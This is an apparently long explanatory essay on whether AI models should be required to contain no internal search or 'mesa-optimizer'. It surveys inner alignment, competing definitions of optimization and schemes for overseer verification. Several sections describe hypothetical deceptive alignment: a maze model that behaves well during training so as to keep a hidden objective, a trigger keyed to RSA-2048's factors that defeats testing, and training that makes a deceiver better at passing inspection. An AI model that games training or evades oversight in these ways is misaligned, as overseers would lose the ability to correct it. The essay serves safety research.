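# Ruling out internal search or learned optimization as a condition on AI models

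## Learned optimizers and the proposal to accept none

A neural network is a mathematical function whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers choose a loss, a score that is low when the network's output is good, and then run a procedure, usually gradient descent, that repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The loss defines what counts as a good output but doesn't specify how the network should produce it.

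A network might use a huge number of learned rules of thumb, or it might have something like a goal, compare several courses of action against it and output the one that scores best. AI safety researchers worry about goal-directed networks in particular because the goal would be a by-product of training that nobody chose. One suggested remedy, here called the no-optimizer condition, is to accept a model only if it runs no such search internally. The reasoning is that a model without an objective cannot have the wrong one.

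### How training can produce an optimizer

The usual vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper calls the training process the base optimizer, since it searches through possible weights for ones that do well on the loss. The trained model is a mesa-optimizer if it also runs a search, meaning that it looks through candidate outputs or plans for ones that score highly on an objective it represents internally. That objective is the mesa-objective. "Mesa" is used as the opposite of "meta", to mean one level down instead of one level up. The term "mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network, not to a smaller agent inside it.

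Evan Hubinger, the paper's first-listed author, used a maze example in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. Engineers train a model on small mazes and reward it for reaching the exit, which a green arrow always marks. If there are only a few mazes, the weights could store the turns for each. With very many, storing the turns takes up much more of the weights, and the more compact solution is a general path-finding routine that takes in the layout, tries out routes internally and returns one that works. This routine also handles mazes that weren't in the training set. Gradient descent tends towards compact solutions of any kind that score well, and search can be one.

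Hubinger and colleagues put the same point as a small model. Measure optimization in bits, one bit for each halving of the field of candidates. Suppose the environment has N kinds of situation, each needing its own policy, and training has P bits to spend. Building a model that can do x bits of search for itself costs training f(x) bits. What remains, P − f(x), goes into hand-tuning the model's responses, and training has to spread that over all N situations. The model's own search goes entirely into whichever situation is in front of it. So each situation receives

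(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total, and training does best by choosing the x that makes this largest. To see how it behaves, take f(x) = x², a cost picked purely for illustration. The best x is then N/2, as long as P can cover it. With P at 10,000 bits and two kinds of situation, the best model does one bit of search. With a hundred kinds it does fifty, and a quarter of the training budget goes on building the searcher.

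The 2019 paper rightly says that this toy model makes "many questionable simplifying assumptions". One is that gradient descent can find the best x. In practice gradient descent moves by small local improvements, and a search algorithm may be useless until most of its parts are in place, so there may be no gradual path to one. The advantage of search also depends on the task. A few fixed rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a model gains nothing there by searching. A penalty on computing time also discourages search, because it favours work that training has done in advance. The argument shows that varied environments favour internal search, but experiments are needed to establish how strongly they do so in real networks. The paper deliberately offered only theory on this question.

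### Why its objective may differ from the loss

The trained maze model might fail in two ways on larger mazes with the green arrow somewhere in the middle. It might get lost, which would mean that its skill did not carry over, or it might walk competently to the arrow instead of the exit. A model that goes to the arrow has a mesa-objective that matched the loss on every training maze but does not match it on the new ones. Hubinger and colleagues call such a model pseudo-aligned. They call the problem of getting the mesa-objective to match the loss inner alignment, and they distinguish it from outer alignment, the older problem of finding a loss that captures what people want.

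The mismatch is possible because training scores only the model's outputs. Training chooses the weights θ to maximize the expected value of the base objective, O_base(π_θ). Here π_θ is the policy (a rule from inputs to actions) that maximizes the expected value of the mesa-objective, O_mesa, given θ. The mesa-objective affects the score only through the policy it produces, so two mesa-objectives that produce the same policy on the training mazes get the same score.

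Training might land on the wrong objective partly because many objectives fit a finite set of mazes and few of them are the intended one. The wrong objective can also be simpler. Detecting a patch of green takes less computation than working out which opening in the wall leads outside, which leaves the model more capacity for planning the route. A bias towards small and fast solutions therefore, if anything, favours the arrow as the objective.

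Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, make a wider claim that does not depend on search. They argue that machine learning rests on an unexamined assumption that training yields models that satisfy the objective they were given. In realistic conditions, they say, approximation, estimation and optimization errors guarantee systematic departures from that objective, however well the engineers specified it. This makes the mismatch more credible, but it is also a problem for the no-optimizer condition, because it implies that a model can miss its objective without having a mesa-objective.

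### Why good behaviour does not reveal the difference

The arrow-seeker and the exit-seeker take the same steps on the training mazes, and so does a model that has no objective and only reacts to local features of the layout. We therefore can't tell the three apart by watching them on those mazes.

Testing on more mazes gives only limited assurance. Hubinger's post *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), based on research he did at OpenAI with guidance from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, begins with the mildest case, in which a model fails at random and nothing about the world changes between training and use. Suppose each run has the same unknown chance of failure, every value of that chance is equally likely beforehand, and the model has completed n runs without failing. The probability of at least one failure in the next m runs is then m/(n + m + 1). After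 a million clean runs, the risk of a failure in use is about 1% over ten thousand runs and about 50% over a million.

Failures can also depend on the input. Engineers often respond with adversarial training, in which they search for inputs that make the model misbehave and train on them. Christiano's counterexample is a model that behaves well unless its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a large number published as a challenge that nobody had factored. The model can check proposed factors with one multiplication, but its developers cannot find the factors to put in a test. It would therefore pass every test they could write, and might still misbehave years later, once someone had published the factors. The case is contrived, but many ordinary facts, such as today's date, are also easy to read and hard to fake convincingly.

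A capable mesa-optimizer could come to exploit such signals without anybody planting them. In the maze example, engineers who have noticed the arrow problem will add training mazes in which the arrow and exit are apart. This corrects a simple arrow-seeker, which heads for the arrow, loses reward and gets adjusted. It can fail if the model represents the fact that it is in training and its objective counts arrows across all future mazes. Hubinger and colleagues work through the arithmetic for a robot on a 3×3 grid with two goal corners, and the same arithmetic applies to the mazes. Suppose there are five mazes, and gradient descent adjusts the weights only during the first two. If the model goes for the arrow at once, training replaces its objective and it reaches only one arrow. If it goes for the exit twice, it keeps its objective and reaches three arrows in the last three mazes. A search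 that ranks plans by arrows reached will therefore return the second plan.

This is deceptive alignment: the model scores well on the loss because doing so serves a different objective later on. This requires no malice, only a search good enough to find that scoring well at first yields three arrows instead of one. The example makes strong assumptions, though, namely that one lapse completely rewrites the objective and that the model has accurate information about the schedule. *Risks from Learned Optimization* lists three requirements for deceptive alignment outside the toy example: the model's objective must extend across weight updates, the model must represent the fact that training is selecting it for something (and for what), and it must predict that the threat of modification will end. The paper acknowledges that it is unclear when training would favour an objective that meets the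 first requirement.

### The proposal in its original forms

If deceptive alignment is possible, checking behaviour cannot rule it out, and checking whether a mesa-objective is the right one requires finding it inside the network and understanding it. A model with no mesa-objective would avoid both problems. Hubinger and colleagues noted in 2019 that inner alignment might need no solution if developers could prevent mesa-optimizers from arising.

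*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* turned that remark into a design. The post uses "acceptability", Christiano's term for a minimum standard of conduct. A model that always behaves acceptably and earns high reward on average should be good enough, and requiring acceptability should not make a hard problem much harder. Honest mistakes are acceptable under this standard, and so is doing nothing of interest. Most of the post asks how an overseer could become confident that a model will meet the standard on inputs nobody can construct, and Hubinger concludes that nearly everything depends on transparency, the ability to see what a network is computing. He then splits the problem according to a conjecture about whether the most capable models will run coherent optimization processes. If they do, the overseer has to find the objective and verify it. If they do not, one option is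 what he calls pure world model transparency, which means training a model that only represents how things are and what follows from what, with no optimization procedure and no objective.

In this design, engineers give the network an architecture that consists only of a world model, train it purely to generate data like the data it has seen, and add a training incentive for it to be easy to inspect. They then inspect it to verify that it has not learned an optimization procedure anyway. A bare world model takes no actions, so a person reads it with the inspection tools and decides what to do. Hubinger questions whether people who consult a network in this way can keep up with rivals who let their networks act. He also gives a reason to extract the world model even if they cannot. If an overseer can read what a model represents about the difference between training and use, developers could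 deploy it only in settings that it cannot tell apart from training.

Microscope AI develops the same idea further. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) credits the interpretability researcher Chris Olah with the underlying insight that studying a trained network teaches people about the data as well as the network. Developers first train a predictive model on data they want to understand, using transparency tools throughout to verify that it performs no optimization, and halt if they detect any. They then study what the model has learned and use that knowledge in their own decisions.

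Hubinger acknowledges, based on Christiano's argument about idealized predictors, that a predictor pushed to the limit of perfect prediction may well contain deceptive optimization. The scheme's safety therefore depends on the inspection, not the training goal. He also calls it an open question whether modelling and optimizing can be separated. He thinks the scheme could suit work that depends on a few important decisions, such as running a company or directing research, where keeping a person in the loop costs little. It would not suit fine motor control, or large numbers of decisions that are each worth too little to justify hiring someone.

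In the same paper, Hubinger also offers the no-optimizer condition as an option for STEM AI and reward modelling. STEM AI is a model that developers train only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, so that it never learns to model people and is less able to deceive them. A model confined to such problems could still create other models that are not confined, so the narrow subject matter is not quite enough. Hubinger therefore says developers could either try to prevent all mesa-optimization, as in microscope AI, or allow it but require it to be myopic, which restricts what the model optimizes for. In reward modelling, one network learns from human feedback to score the behaviour of a second network, the agent, which trains on those scores. Here he suggests verifying that the scoring network performs no optimization and that the agent is myopic.

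These uses differ in how hard it is to meet the condition. In microscope AI and the pure world model scheme that preceded it, people make the choices, so the search happens in their heads. A reward model only has to give scores while a separate network acts. The condition is hardest to meet for STEM AI under a full ban, because people would want the model to find proofs and design molecules by itself, and search is used for tasks like these.

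### What a condition of this kind has to achieve

The no-optimizer condition is an example of what Hubinger calls an acceptability predicate, a property that an overseer checks for in a model because having it is supposed to rule out catastrophe. In work from around 2020, he set out the conditions a good predicate must satisfy. For a model M, S(M) means that M is non-catastrophic, A(M) means that M has the chosen property (here, containing no optimizer), and O_A(M) means that the overseer judges M to have that property, whether or not it does. The overseer can be a team of engineers with inspection tools or a person assisted by an earlier model.

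An acceptability condition A must guarantee that every model satisfying it is non-catastrophic, that is, A(M) → S(M) for every model M. The no-optimizer condition meets this requirement almost by definition if S means only "not deceptively aligned", since only mesa-optimizers can be deceptively aligned. If S means "will not cause a catastrophe by any route", the implication has to be argued for.

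The basic oversight condition, S(M) ∧ O_A(M) → A(M), requires that any non-catastrophic model the overseer passes has the property. Hubinger deliberately left out any requirement on how the overseer performs against catastrophic models, because he did not want the scheme to depend on beating a clever deceiver. There are eight possible combinations of whether a model is non-catastrophic, whether it has the property, and whether the overseer passes it, and the two conditions allow five of them.

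| S: non-catastrophic | A: no optimizer | O_A: overseer passes it | Kind of model | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | Search-free, and the overseer can tell | Effective model space |
| yes | yes | no | Search-free, but the overseer is not convinced | Buffer zone |
| yes | no | no | Runs a search that happens to be harmless | Buffer zone |
| no | no | no | Catastrophic, and the overseer rejects it | Danger zone |
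| no | no | yes | Catastrophic, and the overseer passes it | Danger zone |

Hubinger insists that the danger zone include catastrophic models that the overseer correctly rejects, because training continues after the rejection. In relaxed adversarial training, the scheme he has in mind, the overseer's verdict feeds back into the loss, so gradient descent moves the weights towards whatever the overseer will accept. If a model is deceptive but clumsy, the smallest change that gets it accepted may be one that makes it better at deceiving. From outside, it would look as if the overseer had found a problem and training had fixed it.

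Training therefore has to stay out of the danger zone, and two of the conditions concern its path. The buffer condition requires that no single training step lead from the effective model space into the danger zone, so a model would become unacceptable before it became catastrophic. Overseers won't be able to inspect a model after every step, so in practice the buffer has to be several steps wide. The oversight gradient condition requires that the gradient inside the buffer zone point away from danger. Otherwise, overseers could notice a harmless search and, by correcting it, push the model into a harmful one.

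The last two conditions are performance competitiveness, which requires that the best model in the effective space be not much worse than the best non-catastrophic model anywhere, and training competitiveness, which requires that the checking not make training much harder. Hubinger points out that a wide buffer makes good performance harder to achieve, because developers agree to reject every model in the buffer zone even though those models are harmless.

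The approach also requires training to start from a model that is not already dangerous. Hubinger leaves this condition off the list because it does not depend on the choice of predicate, and he thinks it very likely holds for randomly initialized weights. He is less sure about taking an already trained model and making it safe.

### Why ban every optimizer

These schemes are mainly meant to prevent deceptive alignment, so banning only deceptive models would seem to be enough. That ban would also be less restrictive, since it would still allow all harmless optimizers.

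Hubinger argues for the wider ban because an overseer might catch an optimizer before it becomes deceptive. A check that finds no deception today shows only that the model is not deceptive yet. Once it is, it will use its own search to look for ways past the inspection. Early success could also mislead overseers. They might catch and correct weak models that hide their deception badly, until one arrives that hides it well from the first step on which it has any reason to. Each of the three requirements for deceptive alignment (a longer-range objective, a representation of the training process and a prediction that training will end) adds something to a search that already exists. The arrow-seeking maze model is an optimizer well before it is deceptive, and in that interval it is not yet trying to hide anything, so an overseer who halts training at the first sign of search never has to face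 the deceptive version.

Hubinger and colleagues give some independent support for this order. Gradient descent improves each part of a network given the state of the other parts, so processes that depend on little else should tend to develop before those that depend on a lot. A search for green arrows depends on less than one that also takes account of the training schedule. But the parts need not develop in that order. A network trained on much of the internet may already represent a good deal about how AI training works before it runs any search, and then the first search to appear might need only a small change to become deceptive.

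Using the check as a training signal is also risky. Hubinger notes that relaxed adversarial training can overfit, producing models that pass inspection because training selected them for passing rather than because they have the property. He answers that before a model becomes deceptive, this is an ordinary overfitting problem with no adversary involved, and he expects ordinary methods to handle it. That expectation is harder to rely on when the property is harder to detect by inspecting a network.

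Hubinger's leading candidate around 2020 was myopia rather than a ban on optimizers. In his usage, a myopic model picks its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to the answer a human would have given, and not by the output's consequences. Such a model may still search extensively, but it has no objective for which a later payoff could make up for good behaviour now, so it fails the first requirement for deceptive alignment. In the maze, a myopic model might look through every route for the one closest to what a human would draw, but it would have nothing to gain from three arrows next week. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a later study of how to use powerful predictors safely, also includes myopia in its starting assumption. It assumes that the predictor makes each output the best available prediction and does not shape early outputs to make later ones easier.

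Requiring myopia gives up less capability than ruling out optimizers, but the no-optimizer condition has a simpler appeal. An overseer who finds no search has no objective to interpret or check for myopia. That benefit is worth the models the condition excludes only if four claims all hold.

1. The condition is well defined: there is a fact about whether a given network contains an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues conceded in 2019 that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" existed, and *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* describes the definitions they did give as semi-formal.
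2. Capable models can meet it. If the useful work requires internal search, developers will either ignore the condition or lose to those who do. This is performance competitiveness again.
3. Meeting it makes a model safe. This is the basic acceptability condition, with S covering catastrophe in general and not just deceptive alignment.
4. An overseer can check it. On AXRP Hubinger guessed that most models of 2021 were not mesa-optimizers, but he added that he had "no idea", because nobody could look inside a network well enough to know.

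The four claims all depend on how "optimizer" is defined. If the term covers almost any weighing of alternatives, it is easier to believe that a model without an optimizer is safe, but very hard to believe that such a model could do much. If it covers only an explicit loop over candidate plans, capable models may easily satisfy the condition while doing something just as dangerous by other means. An argument for the proposal has to use the same definition for all four.

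## What counts as an optimizer

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimizer as having three parts: a set of candidates, a procedure that searches through them, and an "objective function that is explicitly represented within the system".

The route-finding algorithm A* (pronounced "A star") has all three. Its inputs are a map, a start and a destination, and it keeps a list of partial routes. At each step it takes the route with the lowest sum of distance covered and estimated distance remaining, and extends it by one move. It stops when the route it takes from the list ends at the destination. The candidates are routes, and the procedure is repeatedly comparing and extending them. The objective is a short route to the destination, and a user can change the destination without changing the rest of the program.

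A system that lacks any of the parts isn't an optimizer. A program that prints every route through a maze lists the candidates but has no way to score them. A thermostat has an explicit target, the temperature on its dial, but it never compares possible actions. It turns on the heating whenever the room is colder than the target.

### Why the definition is about mechanism

Defining an optimizer by its effects, as anything that makes some outcome much more likely than it would otherwise be, is simpler but too broad. The AI researcher Daniel Filan pointed out that a bottle cap would count, because water stays in a bottle far more reliably with the cap on. Hubinger and colleagues use his example to separate optimizing from being the product of optimization. The cap runs no algorithm, but it is the result of its designer's search. They take the same view of image classifiers, which training has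 optimized to label pictures correctly but which generally run no optimization of their own.

Goals are also too easy to find in behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring an objective from what a system does. The 2019 paper uses "behavioural objective" for whatever a perfect version of these methods would recover. It acknowledges that even a brick arguably has such an objective, which gives a score of 1 for doing exactly what the brick does and 0 for anything else. The brick maximizes this objective, but knowing this doesn't help anyone make predictions.

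One of the paper's authors gave another reason in a comment on *Selection vs Control* (2019), a response to the paper by the alignment researcher Abram Demski. A system that searches will still return something that scores well on its objective when the input is very unusual, because that is how searching works. A system that only reacts is more likely to stop working altogether. If this is right, search is what would make a wrong objective dangerous outside the conditions of training. But the author had low confidence in the argument and thought a system might behave coherently across a wide range of inputs without searching. The author also wanted a distinction based only on behaviour, since behaviour causes the damage, but the team had tried and failed to find one. The paper concedes in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent objective.

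A definition by mechanism is also practical for the no-optimizer condition, because an overseer could in principle apply it to a model's weights without running the model. This is useful if running the model might be dangerous.

### How far "search" stretches

The definition is harder to apply to simple arithmetic than to A*. For example, elimination and gradient descent can both solve the equations 2x + y = 5 and x + 3y = 10. Elimination subtracts half of the first equation from the second, which leaves 2.5y = 7.5, so y = 3 and x = 1. It never produces a trial answer, so it has no candidates to score. Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from the guess (0, 0) with a step size of 0.05, moves to (2, 3.5) and then (1.25, 2.5). The error falls from 125 to 12.5 to about 1.6, and the guess eventually settles on (1, 3). Under the 2019 definition, a program that uses gradient descent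 is an optimizer and one that uses elimination is not, although they return the same answer to any such problem.

Even gradient descent is a disputed case. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) lists A* and Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to sample possible continuations, as cases most people would accept. It lists evolution and stochastic gradient descent as cases on which people disagree. All four produce candidates, evaluate them and use the evaluations to narrow the set.

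A language model that always outputs its highest-scoring token (a word or part of a word) is harder to classify. At each position the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a line of code picks the largest. This is literally an optimizer, but so is an image classifier that outputs its highest-scoring label, and Hubinger and colleagues don't count that as one. Both presumably differ from A* in where the scores come from. A* builds a route and then applies a criterion to it, whereas the language model calculates all its scores together and the last step only picks the largest. If that step were enough to make a system an optimizer, practically every classifier would fail the no-optimizer condition. Not counting it leaves open whether the network ran a search to calculate the scores.

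A literal reading can also be too narrow. NicholasKees and janus point out that people rarely list complete solutions and score them. Strong chess players remember a familiar group of pawns as one unit, which reduces the number of positions they have to think about. A good description of the problem can therefore supply many bits of optimization before any comparison starts. People also search over constraints. A chess player looks for threats because any workable plan has to deal with them, and someone planning a long trip knows it will probably involve a flight and therefore an airport. They can work through these threats and subproblems without ever forming a complete plan and scoring it. An overseer looking for scored plans inside a network could miss this kind of search.

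The objective may be just as hard to recognize. In A* it is a location on a map and in Monte Carlo tree search it is an evaluation function, but NicholasKees and janus say nobody knows what form it would take in a network's learned search. They suggest looking for retargetability. A general-purpose search has to accept different targets, if only because it must solve different subproblems, so its target should be an input rather than built in.

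*Searching for Search (old)*, an earlier draft of their post, quotes a looser definition from the alignment researcher John Wentworth. He defines a general search process as one that takes a problem from some broad class and returns a plan that solves it, and he considers listing and testing every option a very inefficient way to do this. His definition fits human planning much better, but arguably it also includes elimination, which takes any solvable set of linear equations and returns the solution.

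### Selection and control

Demski argues that "optimizer" covers two clusters of things, selection processes and control processes. A selection process can construct any candidate, find out how good it is and try again, and only its final output matters. A control process, such as Demski's example of a heat-seeking missile, gets one attempt to reach its target, and each adjustment changes what it can do next. An observer can compare a selection process's choice with a random one because the options are given explicitly, but for a control process the observer has to decide what else might have happened, and perhaps also what the objective is.

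Demski's classifications of particular systems show how much the 2019 definition leaves out. A bottle cap has no meaningful sensors or actuators and belongs in neither cluster. A thermostat is a controller. A plant is like a very complicated thermostat. It achieves complicated things in complicated surroundings, but no part of it obviously represents a target. A guided missile may have a simple world model and an explicit objective but still steer by formula, without comparing alternatives. A chess program is a controller because every move it plays counts, but it contains a selection process because it chooses each move by looking through many. Demski thinks systems start to seem agent-like somewhere before this last stage.

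This is his case for a definition that does not require explicit search. He argues only that a controller might also optimize powerfully for something its designers did not want, not that selection is the wrong thing to study. In the discussion under the post, he added that controllers like the missile could be fairly simple, and that a penalty on computing time, meant to discourage internal search, might not remove them because they do no time-consuming searching. Another participant doubted that such controllers could manage complex tasks, and said that a rocket that has to pick its own target and evade countermeasures would probably need to search. The participant also mentioned AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which play the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 well without any search built into their architecture. They might have learned to search internally, but the participant doubted it.

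Of the linear solvers, gradient descent is selection and elimination is control, although elimination has none of the feedback one expects in a controller. Demski says that as testing an option takes more and more resources, a selection process turns into pure control in the limit, since it must use information about the objective to produce one good answer without trying any, which is what elimination does. The language model is in both clusters. Picking the top token is the weakest kind of selection, a filter applied once, while writing a whole text is control because each token stays in the text and affects what can follow.

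Demski calls the distinction informal and suggests that it may separate two kinds of analysis more than two kinds of object. One can study the chess program as a controller, by how well it plays real games, or as a selection process, by how well it picks moves within its own model of the game. He defines selection by what happens inside the system and control by how well the system does in its surroundings.

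### Systems that return to a target

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an "optimizing system" as a physical system that tends to move from any of a large set of starting configurations to a much smaller set of target configurations, even when something disturbs it along the way. The definition treats the thing that optimizes and the thing it acts on as a single system.

His first example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the current estimate midway, the program will still arrive at the square root of two. Most programs would crash or return a wrong answer if their data were changed like this. A building crew together with its site and materials has the same property. If a vandal removes a wall overnight, the crew rebuilds it and the finished house still matches the blueprint.

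A capped bottle fails Flint's test because it keeps water in but does nothing to bring back a drop that gets out. Filan also raised the case of a human liver, which some definitions might count as an optimizer of its owner's bank balance because the owner could not earn money without it. Flint replied that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and that there is generally no answer to which part is doing the optimizing.

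This definition clearly separates the two linear solvers. Gradient descent recovers if someone overwrites its guess, whereas elimination returns the solution to a different problem if someone changes a coefficient halfway through. A* may also fail the definition, because if someone marks an unexplored junction as explored, the algorithm can miss the best route and has no step to repair the error. A robot that reruns A* whenever something pushes it off course forms an optimizing system with its surroundings. So does a ball in a valley, which Flint accepts as a weak case. *Defining optimization*, a web essay on the same question, also accepts attractors, the states a system settles towards, as optimizers and reserves "agents" for the more interesting class.

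Some methods that reach an optimum also fall outside the definition. A commenter on *Selection vs Control* described a program that takes a convex (bowl-shaped) function, works out its derivative symbolically and solves for the point where the derivative is zero. It finds the minimum directly, without a series of guesses that could recover from a disturbance.

Flint treats a feed-forward network that recognizes faces as an AI system but not an optimizing system. But the definition gives odd results when applied to a network's internal computation. NicholasKees and janus observe that an image classifier starts from a huge variety of pictures, including noise, and narrows them down layer by layer to one confident label. This resembles movement towards a small target, but it is not the kind of optimization that worries people about mesa-optimizers.

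### Measures of behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps them predict it. Two groups of researchers have turned this idea into a calculation.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of a system's outputs y given its inputs x. In one, the system is a device, a direct mapping from inputs to outputs. In the other, it is an agent that mostly takes the best action for some utility function u and sometimes errs. Each explanation averages over many possibilities:

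M_d(y | x) = Σ_d w_d · d(y | x)

M_g(y | x) = Σ_u w_u · π_u(y | x)

Here d ranges over devices, π_u is the policy of an agent with utility function u, and the weights w say how plausible each possibility was beforehand. If agent and device start out equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is

P(agent | y, x) = M_g(y | x) / (M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x)).

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices were rules that reacted to the square in front and the last move, and the agents each wanted to reach one balloon. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured an agent by more than 900 to 1. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, it was almost certainly a device. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, still came out as an agent. But a triangle that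 changed balloons partway looked more like a device until the researchers allowed for agents that switch goals. The result depends on which agents and devices the observer includes.

The classification also depends on how the observer weights the possible descriptions of a system. If the weights favour short programs and ignore running time, any agent can also be described as a device containing a planner, and this description is longer by only a fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues therefore consider weights that also penalize computing time.

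They discuss two informal cases that matter for the no-optimizer condition. Following Dennett, they put a thermostat on the borderline, because describing it as a device ("start heating when it is cold") is about as simple as describing it by its goal ("keep the temperature near the setting"). They also consider the policy network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system. This network plays well even without AlphaGo's usual tree search. Describing it as a device takes a very long list of weights, while "it wants to win" is short, so there is a strong case for describing it in terms of goals even though it is entirely reactive.

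MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Take a utility function U. For every level of expected utility that some policy can achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. Call this set of policies Π_U. A policy π is goal-directed towards U to the extent that some member of the set predicts it better than uniform guessing does:

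MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

D is a decision, Pa_D is the information it depends on, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and it goes towards the side with cheese 80% of the time. The policy that predicts the mouse best also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Its average log-probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or about −0.50, while guessing at random gives log ½, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score doesn't distinguish seeking the cheese from avoiding it.

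The score depends on which variables the researcher picks, and leaving out the variable that a system pursues can make the score misleadingly low. If the class of utility functions is flexible enough, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, which is the same problem as with the brick's behavioural objective. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that scoring a language model against its own text would not reveal much. They also warn that the score can change when circumstances change, and that computing it may be impractical for large problems.

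Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. If the grid contained a black hole instead of cheese, the mouse would end up in the same place whatever it did, and random wandering would be indistinguishable from pursuit. MEG would be zero, since every policy achieves the same utility and the most random one is uniform guessing, but this would not show that the mouse lacks the goal. They also ask whether the original mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger. Further tests could separate some of these goals, but finer distinctions would always remain. They conclude that the scores describe how well a formal model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues take a similar view. They present MEG as measuring the evidence that the chosen variables provide, and say that weak evidence does not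 imply a weak goal.

### The cases side by side

Some of the verdicts below are stated in the sources, and the rest follow from applying the sources' definitions to the same cases. The last row covers a lookup table that stores a planner's answer to every possible input.

| Case | Internal search | Selection or control | Flint's optimizing system | Agent or device | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
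| A* search | Yes | Selection | Not by itself; yes with a robot that keeps replanning | Agent, if the mazes vary enough | High for reaching the destination |
| Bottle cap | No | Neither | No | Device | Zero |
| Thermostat | No | Control | Yes, together with the room | Borderline | High for staying near the set temperature |
| Linear system, elimination | No | Control, as a limiting case | No | Same as gradient descent | High for a small error |
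| Linear system, gradient descent | Yes, though some dispute it | Selection | Yes | Same as elimination | High for a small error |
| Network outputting its top token | Literally yes; no if classifiers don't count | Selection for each token, control for the text | No, for one forward pass | Depends on whether a goal predicts the text better | Maximal for its own text, which is uninformative |
| Lookup table copying a planner | No | Control | Yes, if the planner and its surroundings were | Same as the planner | Same as the planner |

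The cap's MEG is zero because it has only one option, and the highest possible score with one option is log 1, or zero. All the definitions exclude the cap, so it is a poor test for choosing between them. The linear solvers are a better test. Both behavioural measures treat the two programs identically because they use only the programs' answers, whereas the search definition and Flint's depend on how each program computes them.

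### Whether behaving like an agent requires being built like one

Scott Garrabrant, who co-authored the 2019 paper, has asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. If it did, the choice between behavioural and mechanical definitions would matter much less, because a system that behaved like a planner would have to contain one.

A lookup table is the obvious counterexample to defining an optimizer by its behavior. Suppose a planner finds the shortest way out of any maze on a 10×10 grid. Its first move for every possible maze and starting square is recorded in a table, and a second machine only looks up those moves. The two machines behave identically, but the second doesn't compare routes or represent an objective. The planner needs perhaps a page of code, but the table would be impossible to build, because each of the hundred squares can be wall or open, which gives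 2^100 layouts, or about 10^30, before counting the starting squares.

The size matters because a network with a few billion weights can't store 10^30 separate answers. If it solves mazes it has never encountered, it must be computing its answers, though not necessarily by search. A person can get out of many mazes by keeping one hand on the wall, without comparing any routes. A network might learn a far better mapping from mazes to moves, which is known as amortised optimization. A limit on size therefore rules out the lookup table but still allows other methods that don't involve planning.

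The table's behaviour is plausibly evidence that a planner existed at some point, if not in the machine itself, because running a planner is the only practical way to fill in that many correct entries. This weaker claim doesn't help with the no-optimizer condition, which concerns what the network contains now. Every trained network has an optimizer in its history, because gradient descent produced it.

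A commenter on *Selection vs Control* roughly summarized the Good Regulator Theorem to mean that the best possible controllers for a task always include one that works by selection, and noted that other controllers could do equally well without it. Rajcic and Søgaard similarly argue that different systems, and even different algorithms within one system, can be directed at the same goal in radically different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained further classifiers to identify each network's task from its raw weights. These classifiers did no better than chance. The result illustrates how one function can correspond to many sets of weights, but the networks only had to separate clusters of points, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a search would leave a recognizable structure.

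### Which definitions could be a condition on weights

An overseer who has a model's weights can't use a purely behavioural score to determine whether the model contains an optimizer. Two networks that give the same output for every input get the same score in the same environment, even if one plans and the other has learned a table of responses. The score also depends on the behaviour observed, so a deceptive model that behaves well throughout testing could look like an agent with the right goal or like a harmless device. A ban on anything that scored as an agent would exclude AlphaGo's policy network whether or not it searches internally. MacDermott and colleagues hope eventually to calculate MEG with utility functions that take a network's hidden states as input, which would bring it closer to a test of mechanism.

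Flint's definition applies to a network together with its environment, so the same weights could be part of an optimizing system in one setting and not in another. An overseer could apply it to the internal computation alone by disturbing the activations and checking whether the computation still reaches the same result. That test might detect something like gradient descent, but it could miss A* and one-step solvers and flag an ordinary classifier that ignores noise.

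Whether something counts as control also depends on its surroundings, since Demski defines control by success and not by inner workings. Banning control would also leave very little permitted. The 2019 author noted in the comments that reinforcement learning puts every learned agent in the role of a controller, and that this was one reason the paper covered only selection. A rule against both selection and control would exclude a walking robot as well as a planner.

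That leaves the search definition, which is equivalent to the selection half of Demski's distinction, as the usable condition on weights. Its strictness depends on what counts as a candidate and an objective. If an optimizer must have complete plans with scores attached, the condition allows thermostats, missiles that steer by formula, elimination, the lookup table, and a network that solves problems by working through constraints. If an optimizer is any process that takes in a problem and returns a solution, as in Wentworth's definition, the condition rules out the constraint solver, but probably also elimination and much of the useful work people want from a model. Defenders of the no-optimizer condition have to choose a reading between these, and accept that any reading narrow enough to allow capable models will also allow some systems that reliably steer towards a goal.

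## Stored answers and answers searched for at run time

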